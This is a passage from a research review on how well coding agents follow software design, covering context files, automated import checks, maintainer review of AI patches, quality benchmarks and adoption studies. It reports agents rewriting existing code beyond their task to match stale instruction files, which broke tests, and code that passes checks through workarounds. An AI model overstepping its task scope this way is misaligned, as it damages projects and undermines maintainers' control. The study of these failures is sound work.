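This gap exaggerates the benefit. Half of the score measured how well the code matched the design and followed its rules, which an agent that has never seen the design could do only by luck. The score for code quality alone, a fairer comparison, rose from 7.33 to 9.00. Sonnet 4.6 also graded its own work.

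Cervantes, Kazman and Cai (2026) similarly found that code from a language model conformed better to the intended design when the model had an architecture document, according to the summary in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026). This also fits the rebuilding experiment by Sas and colleagues, where fuller documents changed the structure of the code but left the test results almost the same.

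### Context files for an existing project

In existing projects, teams mostly pass on their design through context files, which agents load at the start of each session. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested whether these files help agents fix problems. They used 300 tasks from popular projects and 138 from twelve lesser-known ones whose developers had written context files, averaging 641 words. Four agents tried every task without a file and with one generated by a language model. They also tried the 138 tasks with the developers' own files.

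The generated files lowered the success rate by 0.5% on the popular projects and 2% on the others, and the developers' files raised it by 2.4%. All three differences could easily be due to chance. But the cost per task rose by more than 20%. The agents followed the instructions, which led them to explore more files and run more tests. Overviews of the project's folders, which the makers of coding agents recommend, did not help. Gloaguen and colleagues advise teams to write down only what an agent needs and cannot find in the README, such as unusual conventions.

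According to *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026), another group led by a Zhang, separate from the Kalah group, compared single rules and found that only explicit prohibitions improved performance on their own. Ghimire and Damian give the example "do not refactor unrelated code". A prohibition rules out one mistake and leaves the agent otherwise free, while positive advice can lead it to do extra work. But randomly chosen rules helped about as much as rules that people had selected, so some of the gain may come from having rules at all, regardless of their content.

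### Why the experiments disagree

Most of the disagreement comes from what the researchers graded. Gloaguen and colleagues counted passed tests, while Canedo and Cervantes, Kazman and Cai looked at whether the code matched the design. A context file could make an agent put every new function in the right module and still show no gain in Gloaguen's results. Dente and colleagues also counted passed tests and found a loss, because their agents had to meet extra requirements that earned no credit in the tests.

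The experiments also differed in how much the agent could find out without the document. An agent in an empty folder can't infer that its team wants an event bus, but one in an existing project can see the folders, so an overview mostly repeats what it would have read anyway. Stronger models extract more from code and plain prose, which may be why Canedo's formats mattered most for weaker models.

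Finally, context files can contain very different kinds of instructions. *The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation* (2026) points out that Gloaguen and colleagues did not separate them. A test command, a folder overview and a ban on an import may have opposite effects that cancel out when averaged.

A clear rule has a large effect on structure when researchers test it on its own. In *Precedent or Intent?* (2026), agents added code to programs whose six existing endpoints (the addresses where a program receives requests) all followed a convention the team wanted to abandon. The agents adopted the new convention in 0 of 60 runs without guidance, 38 with a code example, and 59 with a written rule that stated the convention and gave it priority over the existing code. Nearly all the runs passed the tests, whichever convention the agents used. The rule worked as well in a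 context file as in the task description.

This is much better than the result Yu and colleagues got when they supplied rules. The agents in *Precedent or Intent?* ran on newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Sol, but the rules were also different. A rule about how to format an ID applies to every endpoint, and following it takes no judgment. The Django rules apply only under certain conditions, which an agent first has to recognize. No experiment has tried both kinds of rule on the same models, so it's unclear which difference matters more.

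Agents can break a project by following instructions that are out of date. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) gave agents an AGENTS.md file that no longer matched the project. Only 4.2% of the agents' choices followed the code instead of the file. In 20 of its 80 runs, Codex rewrote existing code to fit the file, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of the 20. In one project, it followed the file and replaced a data type with plain text constants, so the tests could no longer find the type. Adding one sentence raised the share of choices that followed the code to 91.4% and stopped the rewriting.

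### One rule as prose and as an automatic check

A dependency rule states which parts of a program may use which others. In prose, the main rule of Canedo's task manager is:

> Services must not call each other directly. They communicate through the event bus.

An agent has to read this, remember it and apply it. A team can also express most of the rule as a short program that inspects the code, here written in Python:

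```
import re, sys
from pathlib import Path

broken = False
for file in Path("src/services").glob("*-service.ts"):
    for target in re.findall(r'from "(.*)"', file.read_text()):
        if target.endswith("-service"):
            print(f"{file.name} imports {target}")
            broken = True
sys.exit(1 if broken else 0)
```

The program reads each service's file and reports any imports from other services. If the file for comments contains the line `import { TaskService } from "./task-service";`, the program prints a message and fails. The project can run it on every change and reject those that fail, whoever wrote them. Real projects would normally use an existing tool such as ESLint, a checker for JavaScript and TypeScript, which recognizes more ways of writing an import than this program does.

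An import check misses dependencies that do not appear as imports. In Canedo's experiment, a new comment had to trigger a notification to the person assigned to the task, but the comment service did not know who that was. The better programs had the router supply that person's name when it created the comment. An agent could instead have the start-up code pass the whole task service to the comment service, which could then call it directly without importing it, and the program would pass the check. In 11 of the 90 programs, Canedo's import check found no violation, but the judge scored them 5 or lower for following the rules, partly because of workarounds like this one.

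The check also doesn't detect when something is missing. The three programs that Sonnet 4.6 wrote with no design had no event bus, yet they had no import violations. The check can raise false alarms too, for example when one service imports only a data type definition from another and calls nothing.

A language model used as a judge can catch some of what the check misses, but it is less consistent. It once gave full marks for obedience to a program that contained a forbidden import. When Canedo had GPT-5 grade 30 of the programs again, its scores for obedience correlated only weakly with Sonnet's (0.37).

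Automatic checks still work better than written instructions for the rules they can express. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) reports 88.3% compliance with ContextCov, a tool that turns the rules in AGENTS.md into automatic checks, and 67.0% with the same rules in the prompt alone. A check also works when the agent has not read the rule. The same paper cites a study by Yang, He and Zhou in which agents that were not reminded to open a project's separate policy file did so in only 12 of 347 runs.

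### Rules that the code already breaks

A context file is useful only if it is accurate. Ghimire and Damian examined 3,602 context files from 3,346 open-source projects. They estimated that 2.2% of the files' 41,090 references to folders and files were wrong, about the same share as in the projects' READMEs.

The dependency rules were much less accurate. Ghimire and Damian found 357 sentences stating such rules, but a program could not check about half of them, for example because they named parts of the system that did not correspond to any folder. A language model translated the others into a checkable form, a person reviewed every translation, and an ordinary program then compared the imports in the code with the resulting 184 rules.

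The code already violated 33 of the 184 rules (18%) on the day the rules were written. The true share is probably higher, because the program missed a violation in 5 of 40 rules that seemed to hold. It also raised 18 false alarms, which people removed from the count.

For 26 of the 33 rules, all the imports that broke the rule were older than the project's first context file. This differs from architecture drift as software engineers usually describe it, in which the gap between a team's intended architecture and its code grows over time. Some rules describe a migration in progress. One file forbids a user-interface library called MUI and says the team is removing it, and the number of forbidden imports fell from 132 to 74 while Ghimire and Damian were tracking it. Another bans a standard Go package from business code that imported it in 107 places, and that number did not change.

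An agent that reads such a rule finds 107 imports in the code that break it. The two experiments with conflicting instructions suggest that the agent will usually follow the rule, which is what the team wants for new code. But it may also rewrite old code that nobody asked it to change. Ghimire and Damian recommend marking such rules as goals and stating the current exceptions and the direction of change. A team can do the same in an automatic check that lists the 107 existing imports as exceptions and fails only on new ones.

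Ghimire and Damian also asked whether agents break the rules more often than people do. They looked at 7,480 commits (saved sets of changes) to code covered by a rule, of which 1,728 had a visible trace of a coding agent.

| | Commits | Added a violation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-assisted | 1,728 | 5 | 0.29% |
| Other | 5,752 | 9 | 0.16% |

The violation rate for agent-assisted commits is about 1.8 times the rate for other commits, but this is based on 14 violations in total, and the difference is not statistically significant. When Ghimire and Damian compared commits within the same project, the odds of a violation were 2.6 times as high for agent-assisted commits, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 10.2. They estimate that they would need about 54,000 commits to settle the question. Some of the "other" commits probably involved agents that left no trace, which would make any real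 difference look smaller.

Both rates are much lower than the 36% or more of patches that violated a rule in SWE-Shield, but the two studies measured different things. Yu and colleagues picked rules relevant to each problem, most of them unwritten, and graded the patches as the agents wrote them. Ghimire and Damian counted breaches of explicit import rules in changes that projects had already accepted, so a reviewer or an automatic check may have caught some violations beforehand.

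## How project maintainers judge AI-written changes

A contributor to an open-source project normally submits a change as a pull request, a proposal to merge an edited copy of the code into the main version. The project's tests and formatting checks run automatically. A maintainer then usually reads the diff, a list of every line the change adds or removes, and merges the change, asks for revisions or rejects it.

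### Why a maintainer turns down a change that works

Suppose users of the bank program report that a transfer can push a balance below zero. A contributor sends this fix:

```
def transfer(source, target, amount):
    if amount > source.balance:
        raise ValueError("not enough money")
    source.withdraw(amount)
    target.deposit(amount)
```

A test that tries to move 50 out of an account holding 30 now passes. But card payments and cash machines also call `withdraw`, and they can still overdraw the account. A maintainer would want the check moved into `withdraw`, where it protects every caller.

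The same patch could have other problems. If the contributor also renamed variables in thirty unrelated files, the maintainer would have to check all thirty for mistakes. If the patch added a function for formatting amounts of money when the project already had one, somebody would have to maintain both. And if the rest of the project signaled this situation with its own `InsufficientFunds` error, code that catches that error would not catch the `ValueError`.

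Putting the check in the wrong place and duplicating a function are design faults, because they affect which part of the program holds a rule. Changing more code than necessary is a fault of scope and mostly takes up the reviewer's time. Breaking a convention can be a trivial matter of style, such as an oddly named variable, or a serious fault, such as an unexpected type of error, which changes the function's interface.

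### METR's review of patches that passed the tests

In March 2026 METR published the study that produced the 68% figure for human-written patches. It used SWE-bench Verified, which Brand and Denain describe as 500 Python problems from GitHub, most of which would take a human engineer less than an hour. A patch counts as a solution if it passes the unit tests. METR wanted to know how many of the passing patches a project would accept.

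Four active maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 of the problems. Two worked on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. They did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch. METR told them that every patch had passed a set of tests and asked them to overlook missing tests, which made the review more lenient than a real one. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

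METR divided each agent's merge rate by 68%, the merge rate for human patches, to allow for the maintainers' inconsistency. If an agent passes the tests on 70% of problems and the maintainers would merge its patches on 34%, METR reports a merge rate of 50% (0.34/0.68). The gap between the pass rate and the merge rate is then 20 points instead of 36.

After the correction, maintainers would still not have merged about half of the patches that passed the tests. Averaged over the five models, the merge rate was 24 percentage points below the test score, and 35 points below it without the correction. METR also tried a softer standard, based on the maintainers' estimates of how far each patch had come toward being mergeable. It counted a patch as a success if it was at least 80% of the way there, as about 85% of the human patches were. The agents' scores were still roughly half of their test scores.

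The size of the correction is uncertain. With only 47 human patches, the 68% could easily be ten points too high or too low, which would turn the 50% in the example into 59% or 44%. Dividing by the 68% also assumes that maintainers are as likely to reject a good AI patch by mistake as a good human one. This may not hold because they may have recognized some of the human patches, which were already in their projects.

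The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches passed the tests but did not solve the problem, and some broke other code. Most of the rest were rejected for code quality, which covered verbose code and disregard for the project's standards. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than the Claude models. Claude Opus 4 had fewer patches that failed the tests than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but more that failed only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on quality.

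METR did not separate design from style within code quality, so the study can't show how many patches put a check in the wrong place and how many were just untidy. The problems also left little room for design, because the average human solution changed about 17 lines.

METR's main caveat is that each agent had a single attempt, whereas a human contributor can revise a change after reading the maintainer's comments. METR therefore did not claim that the models were incapable of mergeable work, and thought better prompting might remove many of the faults. That is plausible for faults of style but less so for faults of design, because when Yu and colleagues showed models of the same period the rules they had violated, most of the violations remained after revision.

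It is also unclear whether the gap is closing. The merge rate rose about 10 points a year more slowly than the test score. If only the best model at each date is counted, the difference shrinks to 4 points, and the margin of error is far larger than that. All five models tested are now old.

### FrontierCode: the maintainer's judgment as a grading scheme

METR's method is hard to repeat for every new model because it takes up maintainers' time. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, had maintainers write down their standards in advance, so that programs and language models could apply them to any number of patches. More than 20 open-source developers built 150 tasks from projects they maintain and spent over 40 hours on each task. The agent receives a short description of the work and the project's testing and style guidelines, and has to infer the rest from the code.

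Each task has its own rubric, a list of weighted criteria. Some criteria are "blockers", faults over which the maintainer would refuse to merge. Others, such as readability, only affect the quality score. The score of a solution is:

score = (weight of the criteria it meets) / (weight of all criteria), if it clears every blocker

score = 0, if it misses any blocker

If an agent tries a task five times, two attempts might clear the blockers and get 80% and 60% of the weight, while the other three each miss one blocker and score zero. The agent's score for the task is then (0.8 + 0.6 + 0 + 0 + 0)/5 = 0.28, although 40% of its attempts were good enough to merge. A FrontierCode score is therefore at or below the share of mergeable attempts. Lu and colleagues ran each model five times at every reasoning effort and published the score from its best level, which slightly favors models with more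 levels.

Several kinds of grader check each patch. Ordinary tests check its behavior, and a language model adapts them when an agent has chosen different function names. This avoids the problem that produced so many zeros in DesBench. The grader also runs the agent's own tests on the original code, where they must fail, because a test that passes there doesn't detect the bug. A scope check limits which files the agent may change and by how much. A language model also judges the quality of the diff against the maintainer's written instructions.

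One task shows what a design blocker looks like. A C++ project printed its warnings directly to the terminal in many places, and the agent had to route them all through a new function, `LOG_WARNING`, which adds the word "warning" at the front. Some warnings run over several lines. In simplified form, the maintainer wanted this:

```
LOG_WARNING() << "This removes identifiers.\n"
              << "Few projects need it.\n";
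```

Claude Opus 4.8 consistently wrote this:

```
LOG_WARNING() << "This removes identifiers.\n";
std::cerr << "Few projects need it.\n";
```

Both versions print the same text, because `LOG_WARNING` currently writes to `std::cerr`, the stream for error messages. But if somebody later sends warnings to a file, the agent's version will put only the first line of each warning there and leave the rest on the terminal. Parnas would have recognized the fault, since the function exists to hide where warnings go and the agent's code depends on where they go. No test of the current program could detect it. The penalty is still steep, because a maintainer could ask for this correction in one sentence, and the patch gets the same zero under the rubric as one that doesn't compile.

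In June 2026 Opus 4.8 scored 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks, called Diamond, ahead of GPT-5.5 with 6.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 4.7%. It scored 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 51.8% on all 150. Because each larger set includes the smaller ones, these scores imply roughly 55% on the middle 50 tasks and 87% on the easiest 50, if every task counts equally and the same effort level gave the best score on each set.

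To make the rubrics reliable, each task's creator tried to pass with a deliberately bad solution, and also wrote a valid solution unlike the official one to check whether the rubric would reject it. Lu and colleagues report that FrontierCode accepts wrong solutions 81% less often than SWE-Bench Pro. They give no score for human contributors, so FrontierCode has no equivalent of METR's 68%.

Cognition, which made the FrontierCode benchmark, also sells a coding agent called Devin. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) advertises one of the company's own models by citing its score of 50.0% on the benchmark's second version. The tasks are private, which keeps them out of training data but also prevents outsiders from examining the rubrics.

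### Version 2.0 and the danger of reading a trend

The second version, 1.1, kept the subsets of 100 and 150 tasks, but a run now scores zero if the agent looks up the solution online, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. The changes in October 2026 were much larger. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes tasks from 55% more projects than version 1.1, with 43% more blocking criteria and reference solutions that change 67% more files and 89% more lines. The tasks now include security patches and performance work.

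Many of the new criteria concern what Cognition calls thoroughness, meaning requirements that the prompt does not state but a careful engineer would infer. If the prompt describes a bug in one function and a sibling function has the same bug, the agent is expected to fix both. The contributor in the bank example missed a similar requirement by fixing transfers but leaving card payments broken.

In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution now differs from the change the project originally accepted, up from 60% in the first version. The benchmark therefore often applies a higher standard to agents than the projects applied at the time.

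Cognition ran the same models on versions 1.1 and 2.0, each at its best reasoning effort:

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | −9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | −10.5 |
| SWE-2 (Cognition) | 50.0% | 23.9% | −26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | −19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | −21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | −26.5 |

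The weaker models' scores fell the most. Opus 5.5 led Kimi K3 by 10 points on the old version and by 28 on the new one, so models with similar scores on the old version were not equally good at larger changes with unstated requirements. Cognition's own model dropped from third to sixth among the eight models the company compared, which suggests that Cognition did not design the new version to favor its own model.

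Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score so far. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) describes Anthropic's own launch comparison, in which Fable 5.2 reached 49.1% on version 2.0, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 42.8% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 41.1%. Anthropic ran Fable 5.2 at extra high effort, while Carbon's figure is for medium effort, so the settings may explain part of the gap between them. At maximum effort, Fable 5.2 scored lower than at extra high and cost an average of $44.70 per task. At high effort, it cost $6.72 and nearly matched the score that Opus 5.5 reached for $12.82.

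The 13.4% in June and the 49.1% in November don't measure how much AI systems improved at producing mergeable work, because the June figure covers only the 50 hardest tasks of the first version and the November figure covers different tasks with stricter criteria. The table shows that the change of version alone would make Opus 5.5 appear nine points worse. A better comparison is between Opus 4.8's 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks of version 1.0 and Opus 5.5's 54.6% on the 100 hardest of version 1.1. That points to real and fast progress, although the rules changed between those versions too.

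### Senior SWE-Bench: how many correct solutions are also good ones

FrontierCode's published score combines correctness and quality, while Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* reports them separately. It has 100 tasks, half of them public, from twelve open-source projects, and most come from pull requests by engineers with at least 100 commits in the project. The instructions read like messages from a colleague. In one, the agent has to find out why a database log on the production servers keeps growing until somebody restarts the system, and is told when the trouble usually starts. That instruction is 549 characters long and names almost nothing in the code, while an example from SWE-Bench Pro is 5,888 characters long and specifies the names and behavior of the functions to write.

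A patch counts as a "basic" solve if it passes all the tests. Tests for new features can't be written in advance to fit however an agent might structure its code, so another agent writes tests for each patch, following an expert's instructions. A "tasteful" solve must also satisfy a task-specific rubric, avoid bloat, follow the project's practices and compare well enough with an expert's solution. Two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, score the patch against the expert's solution, and their average score must be above 2 out of 5.

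| Model | Basic solve rate | Tasteful solve rate | Share of basic solves that were tasteful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61.8% | 39.3% | 64% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.0% | 36.8% | 61% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 62.1% | 34.7% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.2% | 30.5% | 69% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46.8% | 18.1% | 39% |

The last column follows from the other two. Even with the best models, more than a third of the correct patches fail on quality. This roughly agrees with METR's result of about half, although the models here are newer and the judges are different.

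The comparison among the Opus models is fairer than the one between FrontierCode versions, because all the Opus models appear on one leaderboard. From Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, quality improved greatly while correctness hardly changed. Since then the tasteful solve rate has kept rising, but only because the models solve more tasks, and the share of correct patches that were also good has not risen. Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 may be solving harder tasks, on which a good structure is harder to find. With about 100 tasks, each solve rate has a margin of error of roughly ten points in either direction, so the ordering of the top models means little.

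The weak point is the use of language models as judges. Canedo found that two language models barely agreed on whether programs followed a design. The models here also compare each patch with a single expert solution, so an agent that finds a different but equally good structure might lose marks. Snorkel AI set a low passing mark and calibrated it against human reviewers, which reduces this risk but also lets some mediocre patches through.

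### Which criteria are about design

Both benchmarks grade much more than design, and a single quality score mixes it with other things. Their criteria sort roughly as follows:

| Concern | FrontierCode | Senior SWE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | tests of behavior, checks for breakage, quality of the agent's own tests | fixed tests, tests written for each patch |
| Scope | limits on the files, lines and places changed | bloat, minimality |
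| Style | formatting and lint checks, conventions, readability | consistent style, tidiness, documentation |
| Design | sound design patterns, task-specific rules such as the one for `LOG_WARNING` | approach, level of abstraction, use of existing libraries and patterns |

Some criteria belong in two rows. A patch that ignores an existing helper function and writes its own is both bloated and badly designed, so a grader may count it under either. The published results for both benchmarks don't show how many patches fail on each row, so a low score could come mostly from careless formatting or mostly from poor structure. Scope limits can also work against good design. The right fix for the bank's transfers is a small change to `withdraw`, but if ten functions each had their own copy of the check, the best design would replace all ten copies, and a strict limit on changed files would prevent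 that.

Human and automatic reviewers also judge a patch when it arrives. A maintainer who objects to a structure is predicting that it will make later work harder, as in the `LOG_WARNING` rubric. None of the three studies tested such a prediction by making the later change.

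## What happened to real projects that adopted coding agents

The version histories of projects that use coding agents every day record the later code changes that benchmarks leave out. In these projects, a maintainer may also reject an agent's patch, rewrite it a month later, or keep the agent away from the most delicate parts of the program. Benchmarks test an agent working alone, so their scores can't show whether this supervision keeps a design sound. Researchers were slow to study such projects. *A Survey on Large Language Model Impact on Software Evolvability and Maintainability* (Matias, Freire and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 87 papers from 2020 to 2024 and found the evidence fragmented and often limited to isolated tasks.

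### Comparing adopters with similar projects

Comparing a project before and after it adopts an agent is misleading, because most projects grow larger and more complex anyway. Adoption studies therefore use a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose a code scanner finds 100 warnings in a project when it adopts an agent and 150 six months later, while similar projects without an agent go from 100 to 120. The adopter would probably have reached 120 without the agent, so the estimated effect is 150/120, an increase of 25%.

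This comparison works only if the adopters would otherwise have changed in the same way as the comparison projects, an assumption known as "parallel trends". Nobody can observe what would have happened without adoption, but researchers can make the assumption more plausible by choosing comparison projects whose recent history made them about equally likely to adopt, and by checking that the two groups followed similar trends in the months before adoption.

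Projects adopt at different times, so the studies fit a model to the months in which a project had not adopted. In its simplest form, the model is:

log(outcome) = the project's usual level + that month's level across all projects

The model predicts values for each adopter's later months, and the effect is the average gap between the actual and predicted values. A gap of 0.348 on this logarithmic scale is an increase of e^0.348 − 1, or 41.6%.

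### Cursor in open-source projects

He, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, applied this method to Cursor. (This is a different He from the one who built DesBench.) Cursor reads a project's instructions from a file or folder with a fixed name, so the researchers searched GitHub for that name and used the date it first appeared as the adoption date. They found 806 projects with at least ten stars that had adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025. They compared these with 1,380 similar projects, measuring both groups monthly until August 2025.

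They judged speed by the number of commits and lines added. For quality, they used SonarQube to measure the number of warnings, the share of duplicated lines, and the total cognitive complexity of the code.

The projects sped up only briefly. Commits were 55% above the predicted level in the first month and 14.5% above it in the second. Lines added peaked at nearly four times the prediction. After two months the gains were gone, but the extra warnings and complexity remained. Averaged over the months after adoption, warnings were 30.3% higher and complexity 41.6% higher.

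Total complexity tends to rise as a project gains code, so He and colleagues also ran an analysis that held project size constant. The effect on warnings disappeared, but complexity was still about 9% higher. Most of the increase in warnings and complexity therefore came from having more code, and other projects that grew as fast would have had similar problems. The 9% is a better estimate of Cursor's effect on the code itself.

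The same analysis found that projects added fewer lines in the month after their complexity rose, which is what Parnas would have expected. But this effect is too weak to explain why the extra speed vanished, because complexity would have had to rise by about 300% to cancel out the gain. The researchers suspect that many developers tried Cursor, became frustrated and stopped using it. In months when people were still editing Cursor's instruction files, the projects still showed a gain in speed.

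*From Conversation to Contribution* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar decline in 1,240 projects that stored their AI chats alongside the code. Commits linked to a chat fell from 33% of all commits in the first month to 4% after a year. Some developers may have kept using AI but stopped saving their chats. The study found no broad worsening in bug fixes, tests or builds, but it had no comparison group.

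### Agents that write whole pull requests

*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) repeated the Cursor study with more autonomous agents, such as Codex, Claude Code and Devin. Most of the projects adopted them in mid-2025. For 401 projects, the agent was the first AI tool the researchers could detect. Another 117 had already used an AI code editor such as Cursor. An asterisk marks changes that could easily be due to chance.

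| Average change after adoption | Cursor | Agent as the first AI tool | Agent after an AI editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits per month | +2.6%* | +36.3% | +3.1%* |
| Lines added per month | +28.6% | +76.6% | −6.3%* |
| Warnings | +30.3% | +17.7% | +19.0%* |
| Total cognitive complexity | +41.6% | +34.9% | +42.9% |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7.0%* | +7.9%* | −0.9%* |

Projects sped up substantially only if the agent was their first AI tool, but complexity rose in every group. Unlike the Cursor study, this study did not estimate how much of that rise remains when project size is held constant.

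### Architectural smells in Java projects

A project can have many tangled functions and still be well divided into modules. Larsen and Moghaddam (2026), in *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption*, therefore measured how well projects were divided. They followed 74 Java projects for six months before and six months after adopting an agent, most often Claude Code, along with 77 similar projects that had not adopted one.

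A tool called Arcan mapped which parts of each program depend on which and searched the map for four "architectural smells". The most common is a cyclic dependency. If a bank's accounts package and reports package use each other, a programmer can't safely change either without considering the other. The other three are a package that depends on a less stable one, a component that uses many others and that many others use, and an oversized package with too many jobs.

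The number of smells rose by 1.1%, which is well within what chance could produce, while the amount of code rose by 12.8%. Smells per thousand lines therefore fell by 6.7%. Larsen and Moghaddam warn against calling this an improvement, because the projects had about as many smells as before, spread over more code.

Their finding of no change is also uncertain. The data are compatible with anything from an 8% fall in the number of smells to an 11% rise. Projects averaged 333 cyclic dependencies but fewer than ten of each other kind of smell, so the total could hide a change in the rarer kinds. Dependencies on less stable packages rose by 5.8%, but this is not statistically significant after correcting for testing four kinds of smell. Arcan also failed on about a fifth of the monthly snapshots, and the projects that dropped out as a result were mostly among the largest, where architecture matters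 most.

### Projects that write instructions for their agents

Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Pages of Markdown*, asked whether some projects in the study of autonomous agents lost less quality than others. They divided the projects by whether their files included any setup for AI tools, such as rules, coding standards or architecture documents. Among projects whose first AI tool was an agent, complexity rose 53% and warnings rose 24% in those without such files, compared with 27% and 14% in those with them. Commits rose 38% and 28%, respectively.

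This would be a large benefit from a few pages of text, especially since context files barely changed success rates when Gloaguen and colleagues tested them on single tasks. But the files may not be the cause. Fewer than 4% of the projects with context files had one before the month they adopted an agent. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues suggest that the files may restrain the agent directly, reflect a team that is careful in other ways, or help a team learn to work with agents. The projects with files may also have used better models. The researchers treat the result as a hypothesis to test.

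The gap between the groups could also be due to chance. On the logarithmic scale, the two effects on complexity are 0.42 and 0.24, with standard errors of 0.12 and 0.08. The difference is 0.19, with a standard error of 0.14 if the estimates are independent. A gap of that size would not be unusual if there were no real difference.

### Repairs after the merge

Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, followed individual lines of code in 182 projects from May 2025 to May 2026. They classified the purpose of each later commit that changed or deleted one of those lines. Developers and agents changed agent-written lines about as often as human-written ones, but more often to correct something. Within 180 days, bug fixes had changed or deleted 4.0% of agent-written lines and 2.7% of human-written lines. After adjustment for project and file type, the rate of corrective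 changes was 49% higher for agent-written lines, with a plausible range of 5% to 112%.

People made more than half of the bug fixes to agents' lines, though a bug fix does not necessarily point to a poor design. For every additional ten percentage points of pull requests that a project merged without review, later changes to agents' lines were about 6% more frequent relative to human lines. These results suggest that human supervision makes a difference, but projects that skip review may be careless in other ways too.

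### Why the results differ

The studies of Cursor and of Java projects contradict each other less than their headline results imply, because they measured different things. For example, a function with forty branches makes a project more complex but doesn't create a cycle between packages. Larsen and Moghaddam suggest that AI tools may write more complicated code inside modules while keeping to the boundaries between them. They didn't test this, but it fits the experiment by Dente and colleagues, in which agents almost always built the layers they were told to build.

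The two studies also treat size differently. Larsen and Moghaddam read the Cursor results as a sign that quality per line got worse, because warnings rose by 30.3% and lines by only 28.6%. That comparison doesn't work because the 28.6% is the increase in new lines per month, not in the project's total size. When He and colleagues held total size constant, the effect on warnings disappeared.

The projects also differed in language and age. Those that adopted Cursor mostly used TypeScript, Python or JavaScript, and half were less than a year and a half old, while the Java projects averaged more than six years. In an old project, an agent can follow a structure that people have already settled, but in a young one it may help create the structure. *Does AI-Assisted Development Homogenize Software?* (Marchezan, Lefeuvre and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for this. It compared 50 long-lived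 Java and Python projects in 2021, 2024 and 2026 and found quality largely stable, with fewer code smells per line once agents had arrived. The study had no comparison group, though, so other changes over those five years could explain the result. Age also can't be the whole explanation, because the projects that started with an autonomous agent had a median age of nearly three years and their complexity still rose by about a third.

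Complexity rose about as much with the autonomous agents of 2025 as with Cursor, so newer tools did not clearly do better within the period studied. Which tool a project chose may matter more than the tool's release date. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) reports that, on several measures of quality and maintenance, agents differed more from one another than from people.

All three studies estimated effects for about six months after adoption, so their length doesn't explain the disagreement. Six months is a short time for judging an architecture. In the Java data, about 98% of the variation in smells per thousand lines was between projects, and very little came from changes within a project over time. Naur's compiler took about ten years to lose the benefit of its original structure.

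### What adoption studies cannot rule out

A team about to build a large new feature has a good reason to adopt an agent that month. Its code and complexity would have jumped anyway, but the method would attribute the whole jump to the agent. He et al. tried to prevent this by matching projects on six months of activity, which catches growth already under way but not growth a team is only planning. Agarwal et al. later found a possible sign of this problem. In projects that already used an AI editor, complexity was significantly higher than in the comparison projects two months before the first agent pull request. *Agentic Much?* (2026) also found that younger projects were more likely to adopt agents, and young projects often grow quickly.

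The comparison projects may also use AI, since many tools leave no trace in a project's files. He et al. found possible signs of other AI tools in 382 of their 806 Cursor projects. The estimates therefore compare visible adoption with ordinary practice, which already includes some AI. Comparison projects without AI are also getting harder to find. Ghimire and Damian cite an estimate that 22% to 29% of active GitHub projects showed traces of agents by early 2026. An instruction file shows that somebody set up a tool, but not how much the team used it. All the projects were open source, so the results may not hold for companies that require a review of every change.

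A sudden loss of access allows a comparison that doesn't depend on which developers choose to adopt a tool. In June 2026 a US export directive cut off Claude Fable 5 for 19 days, and most of its users switched to the weaker Opus 4.8. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) compared 297 of these users with 8,908 developers who had used Opus 4.8 throughout. Having Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests merged within a week by an estimated 1.4 percentage points, which was not significant (the plausible range was from a fall of 1.4 points to a rise of 4.3). Upgrades to newer Claude models during 2026 made no significant difference either.

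This is the best evidence on the models of mid-2026, but it concerns finished work, not design. About 95% of pull requests were already merging within a week before any upgrade, so there was little room for improvement. Merging was also a weak test of quality. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, authors merged 95% themselves, and 90% had no approval from anyone else, so for most of these changes the only person on record who could have noticed poor structure before the merge was the one who had asked the agent for the code.

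## Why working code can come with poor design

Researchers and engineers have proposed several causes for the gap between how well agents' code works and how well it is structured. Several could be at work at once, but they would produce different patterns and need different remedies.

### Tests that ignore structure

Labs train coding models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program grades each attempt, usually by running tests, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the better attempts. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, recommends basing the main reward for code generation on running the code wherever possible and keeping preference judgments for secondary goals.

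In a simple version of GRPO, a widely used training method, attempt i gets a push of this size:

A_i = R_i − R̄

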